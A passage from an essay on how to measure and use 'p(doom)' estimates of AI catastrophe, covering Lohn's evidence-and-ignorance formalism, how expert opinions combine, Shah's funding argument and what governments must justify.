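| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

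They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but FRI's interviews suggest that the groups differed about the evidence on both sides. The example still shows that a survey could ask how much evidence people have on each side. A p(doom) figure doesn't distinguish someone at 25% who has strong evidence on both sides from someone at 25% who has hardly any.

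The formula can give a near-certain estimate even when ignorance is high. Someone with C at 0.199, N at 0.001 and ignorance at 0.8 would report a probability of 99.5%, the same as Yudkowsky's, while claiming to know only a fifth of what matters. Most people would say that so much ignorance should pull the estimate away from certainty.

Lohn's method also has trouble combining opinions. Two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe have a combined Belief of 32% if the rest of their uncertainty is ignorance. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges this weakness and says that people may be no better at estimating Belief than probability. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

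People who defend p(doom) can reply that decisions require an estimate whether or not anyone writes it down. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made this point in his exchange with Ngo, using the example of funding work to prevent extinction from engineered pandemics. If AI is almost certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing a pandemic rarely changes whether humanity survives. Humanity survives AI in 95% of cases if the risk is 5%, but in only 0.5% if the risk is 99.5%, so on this simple calculation the same pandemic work is worth 190 times as much at the lower risk. A funder who refuses to give a probability but still divides money between the two causes is acting as if the probability fell within some range.

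That is a good reason for a funder to make an estimate, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to believe the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with governments, which have to justify costly restrictions to people who may reasonably disagree. Some government decisions depend less on the exact figure than a funder's do. MIRI's governance team, for instance, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify an international halt. A government that accepted this argument would not need to decide whether the risk was 10% or 99.5%, but it would still have to explain why the risk isn't closer to the superforecasters' 0.38%.
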